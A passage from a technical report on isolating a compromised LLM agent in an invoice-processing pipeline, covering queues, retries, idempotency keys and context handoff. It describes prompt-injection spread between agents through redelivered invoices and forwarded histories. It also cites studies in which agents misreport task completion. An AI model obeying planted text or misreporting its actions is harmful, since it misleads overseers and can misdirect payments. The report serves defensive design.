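- Worker pools: besides its reserved share of the orchestrator's open requests, each reader needs its own process. AWS recommends separate runtimes for agents of different priority, but that wouldn't separate the four readers, which all have the same priority.
- Credentials: besides its own role, each reader needs its own account on any machine it shares with the others. Metere warns that an agent can alter the files a running job reads if both use the same account.
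- Memory: each reader should write to its own area. AWS advises designing agents so that they can keep working when their memory service is unavailable. The company could then cut off shared memory during an investigation while the healthy readers continue.
- Model quota: Amazon's model service shares its capacity across a customer's whole account, so when one agent exceeds the quota, the service may slow down all of them. A reader stuck in a loop could do this before anyone quarantines it. AWS recommends tracking each agent's use and controlling which models it can reach.
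- Message channels: Microsoft suggests separate queues, each with its own workers if necessary. If each reader has its own outgoing queue, the orchestrator can hold back reader 3's records without delaying anyone else's. Once work is in a shared queue, as Amazon Builders' Library's *Avoiding insurmountable queue backlogs* points out, one workload is hard to isolate from another.

Incoming invoices are an exception. If each reader had its own incoming queue and the orchestrator couldn't move invoices between queues, a 90-minute quarantine would leave reader 3's whole share, 720 invoices, waiting. After its return, reader 3 would reduce that backlog by only 2 invoices a minute and need six hours to clear it. It is better for the readers to share one incoming queue, or for the orchestrator to redistribute the work.

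### A cap and a short queue

EffGen, the framework by Srivastava and colleagues, implements a bulkhead as a limit on the number of calls in progress to each resource, plus a queue of limited length. Such a bulkhead works as follows:

1. A new call starts at once if the number in progress is below the limit.
2. Otherwise, it joins the queue if there is room.
3. If the queue is full, the bulkhead refuses the call immediately.
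4. When a call finishes or times out, the first one in the queue takes its place.

Little's law helps with choosing the limit. Under this law, the average number of calls in progress equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time per call. A healthy reader receives 8 invoices a minute and spends 6 seconds on each, so it has 0.8 calls in progress on average. If reader 3 hangs and every call lasts until the two-minute time limit, the number rises towards 16, above the orchestrator's limit of 12.

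With a limit of three calls and a queue of two, reader 3 can hold up only five invoices at a time. It reaches that number in less than 40 seconds. The bulkhead then rejects further invoices, and the orchestrator can try sending them to another reader.

A longer queue would absorb larger bursts but delay more invoices when a reader hangs. A queued invoice may wait two minutes for a place and another two for its own call to time out. AWS's *REL05-BP04 Fail fast and limit queues* warns against long queues partly because software may process requests the sender has already abandoned.

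The limit has to apply to each reader separately. Pydantic's agent framework can also cap concurrent model requests, and it lets several models share one cap. A shared cap helps keep requests within a provider's rate limit, but one hung reader could take up all the slots. The company could set a small cap for each reader within a larger one for the account.

### The backlog after a 90-minute investigation

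Suppose the orchestrator redistributes the work perfectly and investigators need 90 minutes to clear reader 3. With three readers, the backlog grows by 2 invoices a minute and reaches 180. When reader 3 returns, the stage has spare capacity of 8 invoices a minute and works through the backlog in 22.5 minutes.

In general, if $a$ invoices arrive each minute, the stage reads $c$ a minute normally and $q$ during a quarantine of $T$ minutes, and $q < a < c$, then

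$$\text{backlog} = (a-q)\,T, \qquad \text{clearing time} = \frac{(a-q)\,T}{c-a}$$

A backlog of 180 sounds worse than it is. If the readers always take the oldest invoice first, no invoice waits more than about six minutes. But the cost rises steeply as the stage gets closer to full use, because the backlog grows faster and there is less spare capacity to clear it:

| Invoices arriving per minute | Backlog after 90 minutes | Time to clear it |
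|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0 | none |
| 32 | 180 | 22.5 minutes |
| 36 | 540 | 2 hours 15 minutes |
| 39 | 810 | 13.5 hours |

If all four readers were out for 90 minutes, with invoices arriving at 32 a minute, 2,880 would be waiting and the stage would need six hours to catch up. Amazon Builders' Library gives a rule of thumb that recovering from a complete one-hour outage within another hour takes double the capacity. By that rule, the invoice company would need to read 64 invoices a minute to catch up in 90 minutes.

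Later stages have to keep up as well. While the readers are catching up, the checker, payment agent and ledger agent receive 40 invoices a minute instead of 32, and the pipeline needs about 25% more model quota than usual.

Rereading invoices could easily add more work than the lost capacity does. If reader 3 might have been compromised for an hour before the alarm, the company would probably want another reader to repeat the 480 invoices it handled in that hour. With the 180 already waiting, the backlog would be 660 invoices, which would take 82.5 minutes to clear after reader 3 returns. In this example, detecting the problem an hour earlier would save more work than finishing the investigation an hour earlier.

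### Is a spare reader worth paying for?

A fifth reader raises the stage's capacity to 50 invoices a minute. With one reader in quarantine, the other four can still read 40, so no backlog forms at any of the volumes in the table. At 32 arrivals a minute, they could also reread the 480 suspect invoices in an hour, before the investigation ends.

The company needs 25% more readers to do this. AWS's *Zonal services* describes a workload that needs six servers and runs across three separate zones of data centres. To survive the loss of a zone without launching new servers, it has to run nine, or 50% more.

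The cost of an idle spare reader depends on how the company pays for its model. If it pays by the amount of text processed, the spare costs little beyond its server, because it makes no calls while idle. If the company rents fixed model capacity or owns the graphics processors, it pays for the spare all the time. With one 90-minute quarantine a week, it would need the spare for less than 1% of that time.

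Starting a new reader only when a quarantine begins is cheaper than keeping one ready, as AWS's *REL11-BP05 Use static stability to prevent bimodal behavior* acknowledges. If the start takes five minutes, 10 invoices pile up, and the stage then clears them in just over a minute. For this company, starting a reader on demand looks almost as good as keeping one ready. The main risk is that the start fails, for example because the model provider has no free capacity. As a compromise, EffGen provides a pool of running agents, with health checks and a limit on how long each can sit idle.

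The company could also share the work among all five readers, at 6.4 invoices a minute each. That would test the spare constantly, as Gabrielson recommends for fallbacks. But the spare would then read untrusted invoices too, and the text that infected reader 3 could already have reached it, whereas a newly started reader begins with no history.

More than one spare is rarely worthwhile if the readers fail independently. Suppose each reader spends 1% of its time in quarantine. With four readers, the stage is below full strength 3.9% of the time. With a fifth as a spare, it has fewer than four working readers only 0.1% of the time. AWS's *Availability with redundancy* recommends using the fewest spares that reach the required availability, and states that having more than three brings no noticeable gain for almost any workload whose parts are available at least 99% of the time.

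Infections are unlikely to be independent, though. Under the same guidance, operators should consider what can fail together. If ten servers share a zone, operators need ten more elsewhere to survive losing it. Likewise, a fifth copy won't help much against a planted text that compromises all four readers, and the company would need a fallback agent instead.

### When to slow down or turn work away

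When the company can't add readers, it can reduce the work. Whether it should turn work away depends mostly on how useful a late result would be.

Yanacek's *Using load shedding to avoid overload* distinguishes throughput, the requests sent to a server, from goodput, the requests it answers correctly and soon enough for the sender to use. An overloaded server can spend its time on answers that arrive after the sender has given up. Senders often try again, which adds to the load. Load shedding means rejecting the excess requests early so that the server can answer the rest in time.

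Suppose suppliers waited on a website while the readers processed their invoices, and gave up after 30 seconds. With three readers and a single queue, the wait would pass 30 seconds within about eight minutes, and almost every answer after that would come too late. Rejecting 2 of the 32 requests that arrive each minute would keep the other 30 on time.

Ordinary invoices are usually due in days or weeks, so a six-minute wait does no harm and the company should keep accepting them. Amazon's retail business likewise generally accepts customer orders even when a backlog builds up, and handles the most urgent first, according to the Amazon Builders' Library.

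The invoice company could also postpone some of the work. If at least 2 of the 32 invoices that arrive each minute aren't due until next month, the orchestrator can move those to a separate queue for the readers to process in the evening. The three remaining readers can then keep up with the urgent ones. Some Amazon systems similarly use separate queues for excess traffic or old messages.

Slowing intake makes more sense when the backlog would take many hours to clear, as it would after losing all four readers. The company could then limit how fast suppliers can upload invoices, tightening the limit as the queue grows. A suspected infection is another reason to slow intake, because until investigators know which invoice carried the planted text, more invoices from the same source may carry it too. Holding back invoices from that source protects the healthy readers and reduces their workload.

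The order of work matters more if the payment agent is the one in quarantine. Yanacek recommends that an overloaded service finish work it has started before accepting new work. When the agent returns, the company would therefore pay the invoices it has already checked before handling those still waiting for a reader.

Shedding or postponing work can also prevent the software that adds capacity from detecting a shortage. Yanacek describes services that launch more servers when processor load passes a threshold. If load shedding starts at about the same threshold, it keeps the load down, and the new servers launch late or not at all. An orchestrator that postpones invoices to protect three busy readers could delay the launch of a fourth in the same way. It should also count postponed and rejected invoices when it decides whether to start another reader.

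## Messages and half-finished actions left behind by a quarantined agent

When the invoice company cuts off reader 3, some work is still in progress. It falls into four groups:

- Invoices waiting for reader 3. Reader 3 hasn't opened them, so the orchestrator can give them to the other readers, except for any from a source that investigators already suspect.
- Invoices reader 3 was processing. Any of them could contain the planted text, so the orchestrator should hold them.
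- Records reader 3 has sent but the checker hasn't opened. The orchestrator should hold these as evidence and get new records from the original invoices.
- Actions begun in the outside world. A reader has few of these, but a quarantined payment agent may have just asked the bank for a transfer. Someone has to find out what the bank did before anyone repeats the request.

Outside actions are the hardest to deal with, because repeating one can pay a supplier twice and dropping one can leave the supplier unpaid.

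### Why agents' work is hard to repeat safely

*Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) examines failures on a platform where agents write, test and repair software. The platform's own team recorded 147 incidents across 81 runs. These were reliability failures rather than attacks, but a quarantine creates a similar situation, in which one attempt stops partway and another takes over.

Ordinary retry software assumes that a request is safe to repeat, that a slow reply signals a failure and that discarding a request wastes nothing. Shaikh and colleagues found that none of these assumptions holds for agents' work. Developers usually make a request safe to repeat by attaching an idempotency key, a label that stays the same on every attempt so that the receiving service can recognise and ignore repeats. But developers have to know in advance which actions need a key, and an agent chooses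 its actions while it runs.

In one incident, a service kept its event log outside the workspace that the platform cleans between attempts. Over four hours and six attempts at one task, 21 events piled up in the log. A test that expected exactly one event found three, some of them left over from earlier attempts, and failed. The code was correct, but no agent could have passed the test. A replacement reader could have the same problem if it found reader 3's half-written records in a shared folder.

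The study derives two conditions for reliable retries:

- Identity adequacy: the labels that software uses must tell apart things that are different.
- Evidence adequacy: a decision to stop or retry needs evidence that can change when the situation changes, that belongs to the thing it is supposed to measure, and that comes out the same under the same conditions.

The platform's stall detector, which stops agents that make no progress, failed on both. It compared the name of the failing check between rounds, which stayed the same whether an agent had fixed four defects or none. It therefore stopped every model-driven repair in the third round, and one run went from six working components to three.

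The invoice company could make similar mistakes. Suppose it quarantines the payment agent, and a replacement checks the ledger to see whether an invoice has been paid. The ledger agent adds an entry only after the payment agent reports a payment, so if an entry is missing, the replacement can't tell whether the payment was never sent or the quarantine cut off the report. If the company labels payments by supplier and amount, two equal monthly invoices also get the same label, and the replacement may skip the second.

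#### A ledger of completed actions

*Agent Mesh* proposes seven mechanisms that apply to a whole delegated task rather than to single messages. Some deal with stalled agents, budgets and faulty checks. The effect ledger, which stores a fingerprint of every change an agent has made, would be the most useful for a quarantine. A retried task or a replacement agent would check the ledger and skip changes already made.

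Shaikh and colleagues have specified this ledger but not built it. The platform already gives each set of saved changes an identifier, but the identifier includes a transaction number, so identical changes from two attempts get different identifiers. Leaving out the transaction number would make repeats recognisable.

The platform has a narrower safeguard against duplicates for its own recovery actions. Before starting one, the software takes a lock labelled with the failure and the recovery strategy, and the database refuses a second lock with the same label. This works because someone listed the recovery actions in advance, which nobody had done for writes to the event log.

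A refused duplicate also needs its own error message. On this platform, a refused duplicate, a stalled agent and an exhausted budget all led to the same fatal result, even though the lock is meant to refuse duplicates. In the invoice pipeline, a circuit breaker that counted these refusals as errors could cut off a healthy replacement.

Some of the mechanisms in use seem to have helped. In one incident, the platform reopened five components because of a fault in two, and agents then broke working code in the other three. After the team changed how the platform assigns repairs, it reopened only two. But the platform was also changing in other ways, there was no comparison group, and the team was judging its own system. Although the study is good evidence that leftovers from earlier attempts cause failures, it is weak evidence of how much the remedies help.

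### Did the payment go through?

Suppose the payment agent sent the bank a request to pay an invoice and went into quarantine before the reply came. The bank may never have received the request, may still be processing it, or may have paid the invoice and sent a confirmation that was lost.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how agents handle uncertainty about whether an action succeeded, using 25,930 runs with nine models on simulated services such as billing and email. When an action had succeeded but the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before trying again. When the request was still in transit, they repeated it in 56% of runs, usually after checking and finding nothing. When the network delivered a request twice, 74% of runs ended with a duplicate, because the agent saw no error.

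Checking the service's records can't prevent a delayed request from causing a duplicate unless the agent knows how long the delay can last. Li proves this by comparing a lost request with a late one. An agent that always completes the job must eventually resend a lost request. Until a late request takes effect, the agent sees the same thing in both cases, so it resends the request in both. If the agent always resends within a time $T$, and a completed action takes up to $\lambda$ to show up in the service's records, any request delayed by more than $T + \lambda$ leads to a duplicate.

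Waiting before checking works well if the longest possible delay is short and known. In a test with delays of up to two hours, waiting for an hour led to exactly one action in 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes. When software automatically attached idempotency keys, the figures were 94% and a minute and a half.

Most of the simulated services didn't accept keys at first. When Li made them all accept keys, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries of delayed requests that reused the original key produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried, for instance by adding "-retry1".

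#### A key that survives a change of agent

A replacement agent needs the same key as the agent it replaces, so some common ways of computing the key won't work. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's ID, the type of action, the contents of the request and a time window. This works for an agent that promptly retries its own action. A replacement has a different ID, probably acts in a later time window and may word the payment reference differently. Any one of these differences produces a new key, and the bank then treats the retry as a new payment.

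The invoice company could avoid this by giving each invoice an ID on arrival, before any agent reads it. Ordinary software would then attach that ID to the payment request as its key. Li similarly recommends that the software around an agent assign one key to each intended action and override any other key the agent supplies.

The simulated billing service followed the rules of Stripe, a payment company. If a client repeats a key with the same details, the service returns the original result, and if the details differ, it rejects the request. If reader 3 put the attacker's account number in a record and the invoice company later tried to pay the right account under the same key, a rejection would show that the bank already had a payment order with other details. The company should try to stop or recover that payment before paying again under a new key.

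If the bank doesn't accept keys, a person should probably decide whether to repeat the action. When a simulated service offered no way to check whether an action had gone through, the strongest models asked a human operator in 87% of runs and duplicated the action in 13%. When the service did offer a check, the models trusted it even though it couldn't show delayed requests, and in 28–31% of runs they duplicated actions that weren't safe to repeat.

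The orchestrator shouldn't resend payments automatically either. Automatic retries by software beneath the agent reduced the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. The company also can't rely on the payment agent's report. Even agents that weren't compromised reported completing the task in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

### How a queue gives the infecting invoice to another reader

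Suppose the four readers fetch invoices from a shared queue in SQS, Amazon's queueing service. SQS hides a fetched message until the worker acknowledges it by deleting it, or until a timeout expires. The timeout is 30 seconds by default and 12 hours at most, according to AWS's *Amazon SQS visibility timeout*. Once a message reaches the limit on deliveries, which AWS calls the maximum receive count, it goes to the dead-letter queue.

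Redelivery protects against crashes, but it can also spread an infection. With a limit of three deliveries:

1. Reader 3 fetches the invoice with the planted text, and the quarantine interrupts it before it deletes the invoice. Once the deny-all policy is in force, reader 3 can't delete it later either.
2. The invoice reappears 30 seconds after reader 3 fetched it. Reader 1 fetches it and reads the same planted text.
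3. If monitoring flags reader 1 as well, the invoice reappears again, and reader 2 fetches it.
4. If reader 2 also fails to delete it, the invoice has used up its three deliveries and goes to the dead-letter queue.

The planted text can therefore reach three readers in just over a minute. If all three are quarantined, the one remaining reader handles 10 of the 32 invoices that arrive each minute, so the backlog grows by 22 a minute.

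AWS recommends a delivery limit high enough to allow sufficient retries, and its *Amazon Simple Queue Service* uses five in an example. Five deliveries are enough for the invoice to reach all four readers. With a limit of one, the invoice would go to the dead-letter queue after its first failure, but so would every harmless invoice whose reader crashed. If one reading in 1,000 fails for ordinary reasons, that adds about two invoices an hour for someone to review, which seems acceptable.

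Even a limit of one doesn't guarantee a single delivery. AWS's *Amazon SQS at-least-once delivery* explains that SQS stores copies of each message on several servers, and a worker may receive a message again if one of those servers is unavailable when the message is deleted. AWS therefore tells developers to make their applications idempotent. A payment agent can do this with an idempotency key, but an agent that reads messages has no equivalent, because rereading planted text gives that text another chance to influence it.

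#### Infecting messages that never fail

The dead-letter queue doesn't help if reader 3 finishes the invoice normally, sending a record with the attacker's account number and deleting the invoice. AWS notes that some of its software libraries delete messages automatically after successful processing. AWS's *Capturing problematic messages in Amazon SQS* describes dead-letter queues as protection against "poison pill" messages, which workers can receive but can't process. An infecting invoice can be easy to process, so it may have left the queue without counting as a failure by the time the alarm sounds.

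The infection can still come back when the company rereads reader 3's 480 invoices from the hour before the alarm, because the invoice that infected reader 3 is probably among them. Sharing them out among the healthy readers could infect another one. It would be safer to start with the simple program that reads standard layouts, and to give the invoices it can't read to a single reader whose records are held until someone has checked them. The company also needs its own copies of the invoices, since the queue has deleted them.

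An attacker might want an invoice to end up in the dead-letter queue. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that attackers can craft documents that always fail, which turns the queue into long-term storage for malicious text. If several agents share a dead-letter queue, each can add its own copy. An agent assigned to clear that queue would then read all of them.

### What to copy from AgentR

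Samanta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentR*, describe a smaller system, a prototype that uses language models to analyse scientific papers. It splits the work into queued jobs and sorts interrupted jobs by cause:

- After a temporary failure, such as a network error, it retries the job up to three times, with a longer pause each time.
- If the user has run out of credit, it stops the job, and the user can resume it after topping up.
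- If the user has deleted the project or paper that a job belongs to, the job is an orphan. Workers check for this before each model call and drop orphans without calling the model.

In a small development dataset, 129 of 130 jobs finished, and the one failure was an email notification. No orphans occurred, so the data don't show how well the check works.

The orphan check is still worth copying because it puts a quick database lookup just before the model reads anything. The invoice company could check at the same point whether a message's sender or source is in quarantine. This would also catch messages that had already left the queue when the quarantine began.

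AgentR's retries are less suitable for suspect messages. It treats a badly formed model answer as a temporary failure and tries again, so if planted text caused the bad answer, the model rereads that text. The command for resuming all of a user's failed jobs checks that the parent project exists and that the user has credit, but it doesn't inspect the jobs' contents. AgentR also can't yet fully rebuild its main jobs if the queue loses its data, so the invoice company should also record unfinished work outside the queue.

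### What a quarantine-aware queue needs

*Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a queue designed for quarantine. A program on each machine handles every message and outside action, and records which agent read what. When an alarm identifies a bad output, Airlock uses these records to trace everything that used that output. It can then pause an agent, or hold a single queued message or planned action.

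Following the records matters because most of the harm is still to come when the alarm sounds. In tests of seven workflows with late alarms, 76 harmful actions were still preventable, and agents had issued only one of them. The rest would have come from later work based on the bad output, so holding queued actions would have prevented almost none of them. Similarly, the invoice company's checker opens most records within seconds, so few of reader 3's records are unread at the alarm, but up to 480 from the previous hour may have reached the checker, the payment agent or the bank.

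Airlock prevented every later harmful action in all 54 test runs with faults, while blocking only the faulty agent's output did so in three. Airlock's total running time stayed within 8.5% of a comparison system's. Those tests used scripted workers, but Airlock also prevented all wrong actions after the alarm in a smart-home test with real language models.

Airlock needs an alarm that names the right source, doesn't defend against agents that adapt to evade it, and depends on a central program to collect the records. In a test with 63 sites, that program fell 52 to 91 seconds behind, and only 1 of 22 runs avoided harmful actions after the alarm.

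A simpler version for the invoice company would need at least the following.

The orchestrator should hold every record that reader 3 has sent since the company last had good reason to believe the reader was healthy. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a coordinator that silently drops messages from quarantined senders instead. Dropping them protects the recipients, but it destroys evidence and leaves dependents waiting for records that will never come.

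Each record of origin should include the invoice's ID, the name of the reader and the time of reading. SQS gives a message a new ID and a new arrival time when an operator replays it from the dead-letter queue, according to AWS's *Learn how to configure a dead-letter queue redrive in Amazon SQS*, so the queue's own labels aren't enough. A payment key based on the queue's message ID would also change, and the company could pay twice.

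The company should inspect leftover messages before replaying them, because SQS can't filter or change messages during a replay and by default returns them to the queue they came from. It should send them to a separate queue instead, where a person or a simple program clears each one. AWS's *Troubleshoot Amazon SQS dead-letter queue and DLQ redrive issues* warns that viewing a message in the console counts as a delivery. If the limit is three deliveries, an investigator who views an invoice in the main queue three times sends it to the dead-letter queue.

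SQS replays the oldest messages first, but new messages can arrive in between, so the original order may be lost. If a supplier sends a correction while the original invoice is on hold, the original may reach the readers last and overwrite the corrected amount. An ordered SQS queue can group messages, for example by supplier, and while a worker has one message, the rest of its group waits. Holding an invoice this way delays only that supplier's messages, but the hold can last at most 12 hours. In a longer investigation, the company would have to move that supplier's later invoices aside too and replay them all in order.

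### Undoing completed actions

Some of the agent's actions will have gone through before the quarantine, so the company should decide in advance how to undo or correct each kind. It can cancel out a false ledger entry with a correcting one, and it can ask the bank to recall a payment, though the money may be gone. It can't take back an email, only send a correction.

An undo step needs as much care as the original action. It should have its own key, so that two investigators don't both claim the same refund, and it should name the exact payment, to avoid refunding the wrong one. Li checked for this mistake when grading agents that had to refund a duplicate charge and leave the original alone. Li also counted a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it, because a refund doesn't erase the harm.

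Restarting a workflow from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its earlier state, doesn't undo anything outside the workflow. Zhan and colleagues tested this with LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. Restoring a checkpoint from before the fault prevented further harmful actions, but the workflow then reran 111 tasks and repeated 25 outside actions. In the invoice pipeline, restoring a checkpoint from before a payment would list the invoice as unpaid again but wouldn't return the money.

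### The cost of holding too much

Holding everything that reader 3 could have affected is safest, but most of that work may be fine. In Airlock's 54 test runs, stopping every task downstream of the faulty agent prevented all harmful actions after the alarm, but the median run kept only 38% of the healthy work at risk. Pausing only the agents that had used bad data kept 83%. Airlock's most selective setting, which can let those agents continue while blocking only their risky actions, kept 100%.

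When faults spread little, the two Airlock settings gave similar results, but the selective one needed about twice as many control messages. When a fault spread widely, the selective setting kept 100% of healthy work, while pausing agents kept 54%. In the smart-home test, a faulty calendar entry had reached every meeting room's plan. Pausing agents left all six of a user's questions unanswered, while the selective setting answered five correctly and got the one about the affected room wrong. For invoices, the selective setting would mean letting the checker continue while holding payments based on reader 3's records.

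Origin records also reduce how much people have to check. If someone needs two minutes to compare a record with its invoice, checking reader 3's 480 records from the last hour takes 16 hours. If the company can't tell which reader produced which record, it has to check all 1,920, which takes 64 hours. It could start with records whose bank account differs from the one on file. If there are 12 of those, checking them takes 24 minutes, but checking only those would miss an attack that changed the amounts.

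Messages on hold can also expire. In a standard SQS queue, moving a message to the dead-letter queue doesn't reset its age. In AWS's example, a message spends one day in the main queue, moves to a dead-letter queue with a four-day limit, and is deleted three days later. An invoice put on hold on Friday evening could be deleted on Monday evening, along with any evidence in it. AWS recommends a longer limit for the dead-letter queue than for the main one.

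Agents can waste a lot of effort on blocked work, too. Shaikh and colleagues recorded 12 incidents in which the platform's checks blocked correct work. In the most wasteful, an agent took 107 turns without getting any change accepted, because the platform had blocked it from reading the file that contained the defect. The orchestrator should therefore tell dependents which invoices are on hold and give them other work, so they don't keep asking for the missing records.

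## Handing a conversation to another model: the ContinuityBench failover tests

While investigators go through reader 3's messages, another agent has to continue its work and needs a record of what has been done so far. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the software around an agent normally sends the model the whole conversation each time, including instructions, earlier messages and tool results. In principle, the software can hand the conversation to another model by sending that text to a different address. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) tests how well this works when a model provider fails in the middle of a conversation.

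### A fact at the start and a failure at the end

The test uses 150 synthetic conversations of 7 to 11 messages. In the first message, the user states a fact, such as a preference for Thai food. Unrelated chat follows, and in the last message the user asks for the fact. Thirty conversations cover each of five kinds of fact: preferences, invented terms, names, numbers and dates.

A proxy, a program that passes requests from an application to a model provider, sends each conversation to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. When the final question arrives, the proxy simulates a time-out, a server error or a refusal for too many requests, and switches to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Pandey and Singh compared two versions of the proxy that differ in one line of code. The stateless version forwards only the user's last message, while the history-forwarding version forwards the whole conversation.

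Each version went through the 150 conversations five times, with 100 running at once. An answer that contained the exact fact counted as correct, and another model, GPT-4o, judged the rest.

The stateless version preserved the fact in 0 of 750 cases and the history-forwarding version in 744, or 99.2%. In the other six, Claude had the full history but left out a detail, such as the day in a date.

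Neither figure is surprising. A model that sees only "Which cuisine did I say I prefer?" can't know the answer, and finding a fact in about nine short messages is easy. The 750 cases are 150 cases repeated five times, with the models' randomness set to zero. Four runs had one failure each and the other had two, so the same conversation may have failed in every run.

The stateless version may also be weaker than the products companies use. Pandey and Singh call it the industry standard, but they also describe LiteLLM, an open-source gateway to many model providers, as forwarding the identical request when a provider fails. In the request format they use, that request already contains the whole conversation, so resending it would lose nothing. Pandey and Singh both work for Metriqual, whose API Gateway offers automatic failover between providers, so they have a commercial interest in a large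 gap.

The models are also old. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists this version of Claude as retired from the company's own service in October 2025, so nobody can repeat the test there unchanged. Newer models would presumably recall the fact at least as well.

The result still matters for an orchestrator that passes on only the latest message. Suppose a long invoice gives its currency on page one and its total on page six, and reader 3 drops out after page five. A replacement that receives only page six sees a total of 5,000 and has to guess the currency.

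### What the extra text costs in time

Sending the history added almost no time. In the fifth run, the only one with published timings, the median answer took 4.5 seconds with the history and 4.3 without. When Pandey and Singh compared the two answers to each conversation, the one with the history was slower by a mean of 0.06 seconds but faster by a median of 0.45 seconds.

In 5% of the pairs, the history-forwarding version was at least 13.6 seconds slower. Pandey and Singh attribute this to longer conversations taking more time to process, but their other figures don't support that explanation very well. The slowest 5% of answers took at least 18.2 seconds without the history and 17.6 seconds with it, and conversations of 11 messages had a slightly shorter median time than those of 9. If either version occasionally takes 18 seconds for unrelated reasons, some pairs will match a slow answer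 with a fast one and show a gap of this size.

The tail is probably due more to the provider's service than to the history, but operators have to allow for it either way. A 10-second time limit on the fallback would have cut off between 5% and 25% of the answers in both versions.

These conversations held only 1 to 3 kilobytes of text, and an agent that has worked for an hour may have a far longer history. The timings are weak evidence of how long it would take to hand over that much text.

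### When histories get mixed up

Early tests with five conversations at a time worked almost perfectly. With 100 at a time, preservation fell to about 28% because Claude was receiving pieces of other conversations. The test software kept all the histories in one shared cache, which parallel tasks changed while others were using it. A request for conversation A could include a fact that conversation B had stored milliseconds earlier.

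Pandey and Singh fixed this by giving each conversation its own copy of its history before any other task could run. The fault was in their test software, not the proxy, but they warn that any gateway that stores histories could have the same problem.

A related bug exposed real users' data in March 2023. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after some people saw titles from other users' chat histories. OpenAI's servers shared a pool of connections to a cache. If software cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed on the connection, and the next request could receive it. This usually caused an error, but sometimes the stray reply looked valid because it had the expected format. The bug may also have exposed some payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who used the service during a nine-hour period.

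The bug became a serious problem when OpenAI accidentally introduced a change that caused a spike in cancelled requests. A quarantine also cancels many requests at once, just as the orchestrator starts moving histories between agents.

In the invoice pipeline, mixed histories could attach one supplier's bank account to another supplier's amount, or copy the planted text from reader 3's conversation into a healthy reader's. OpenAI's fixes included a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it. The invoice company could similarly label each stored history with its invoice ID and have the orchestrator reject any history whose label doesn't match the request.

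### How retries locked out the fallback

For a while, Pandey and Singh also used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash as a fallback, on a free plan that allowed 15 requests a minute. When 100 conversations failed over to it at once, it accepted a few requests and refused the rest. Each refused request was retried exactly two seconds later, so the retries all arrived at the same moment.

Eighty-five requests retrying every two seconds make 2,550 attempts a minute, 170 times what the plan allowed. Gemini stayed locked out, the proxy ran out of network connections and crashed, and preservation fell to zero. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) warns that a retry storm like this can continue until the whole system fails.

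The usual remedy is exponential backoff with jitter, which means that each wait is about twice as long as the one before, plus a random amount. Pandey and Singh set the wait as

$$t = \min\bigl(30\ \text{s},\; 2^a + U(0,1)\bigr)$$

where $a$ is the attempt number, counted from 0, and $U(0,1)$ is a random number of seconds between 0 and 1. The waits are then:

| Attempt number $a$ | Wait |
|---|---|
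| 0 | 1–2 seconds |
| 1 | 2–3 seconds |
| 2 | 4–5 seconds |
| 3 | 8–9 seconds |
| 4 | 16–17 seconds |
| 5 and above | 30 seconds |

The doubling makes requests arrive less often, but AWS points out that without the random part, clients that failed together would still retry together. Google Cloud documents nearly the same formula, with a typical cap of 32 or 64 seconds, and tells developers to draw a new random number for every retry.

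Pandey and Singh write that backoff with jitter is "necessary and sufficient" to prevent the storm. Their evidence doesn't show that it is sufficient, because they dropped Gemini from the final runs and so demonstrated the method only with Anthropic's service as the fallback.

The formula probably wouldn't have made the Gemini test succeed. Pandey and Singh allow at most five attempts per request, and even five full waits add up to only 31–36 seconds. In that time, Gemini's plan would allow 15 requests, or perhaps 30 if the quota reset partway through, so at least 70 of the 100 conversations would get no answer. Serving them all would take more than six minutes, however well the retries were spaced.

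Brooker (2022), in *What is Backoff For?*, explains why. Backoff spreads out a short spike, but in a long overload it helps only if it reduces the total work. It does this for a small number of workers that each finish one job before starting the next, because a waiting worker isn't sending anything else, but not for a million independent website visitors, because new ones keep arriving whether or not earlier ones are waiting.

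The invoice pipeline is closer to the second case, since its orchestrator can keep only 12 requests open. Suppose all four readers are in quarantine and the fallback model accepts 15 requests a minute. Backoff would protect the fallback from a storm of requests, but 32 invoices would still arrive each minute, so the queue would grow by 17 a minute. The orchestrator has both the arrival rate and the fallback's limit, so it would do better to send 15 invoices a minute from the start, most urgent first, than to send more and have the fallback refuse the excess.

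### An outage leaves a trustworthy history

Pandey and Singh simulated outages in which GPT-4o mini had been working normally until it became unavailable, so the whole conversation history was safe to forward. A quarantined agent's history may not be safe to forward, because the problem that led to the quarantine may also have affected the history.

In the test, a sentence from the first message reached the new model and determined its answer in 99.2% of cases. If that sentence had been a planted instruction to change bank account numbers, the proxy would have delivered it just as reliably. The study didn't test whether Claude would have obeyed it. Later sections cover evidence on how carried-over text compromises a replacement model.

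Even without an attack, a new model may trust the old one's work too much. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tested every pairing of nine models by having one conduct a conversation and the other write only the last reply. In one of their two tests, the models answered a series of questions about a passage. Some models did worse after another model's answers than after their own, although they still had the passage. Khraishi and colleagues suggest that the new model sometimes stays consistent with the earlier answers instead of checking the passage again.

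The effects on that test were small, at most about 4.5 points out of 100 in either direction. On a test of following instructions that build up over three turns, switching models changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points. The gains mostly came when a weaker model took over from a strong one and had its good responses as examples.

This is a reason for the invoice company to keep reader 3's half-finished records away from its replacement. If the replacement can see both the invoice and reader 3's record, it might keep the false account number instead of reading the right one off the invoice.

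### How much history a replacement needs

Leaving out the history is safer, but the replacement model may then do worse work. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 500 programming tasks by switching models partway through a task. The new model always received the files its predecessor had edited, along with the full history, a summary or no history.

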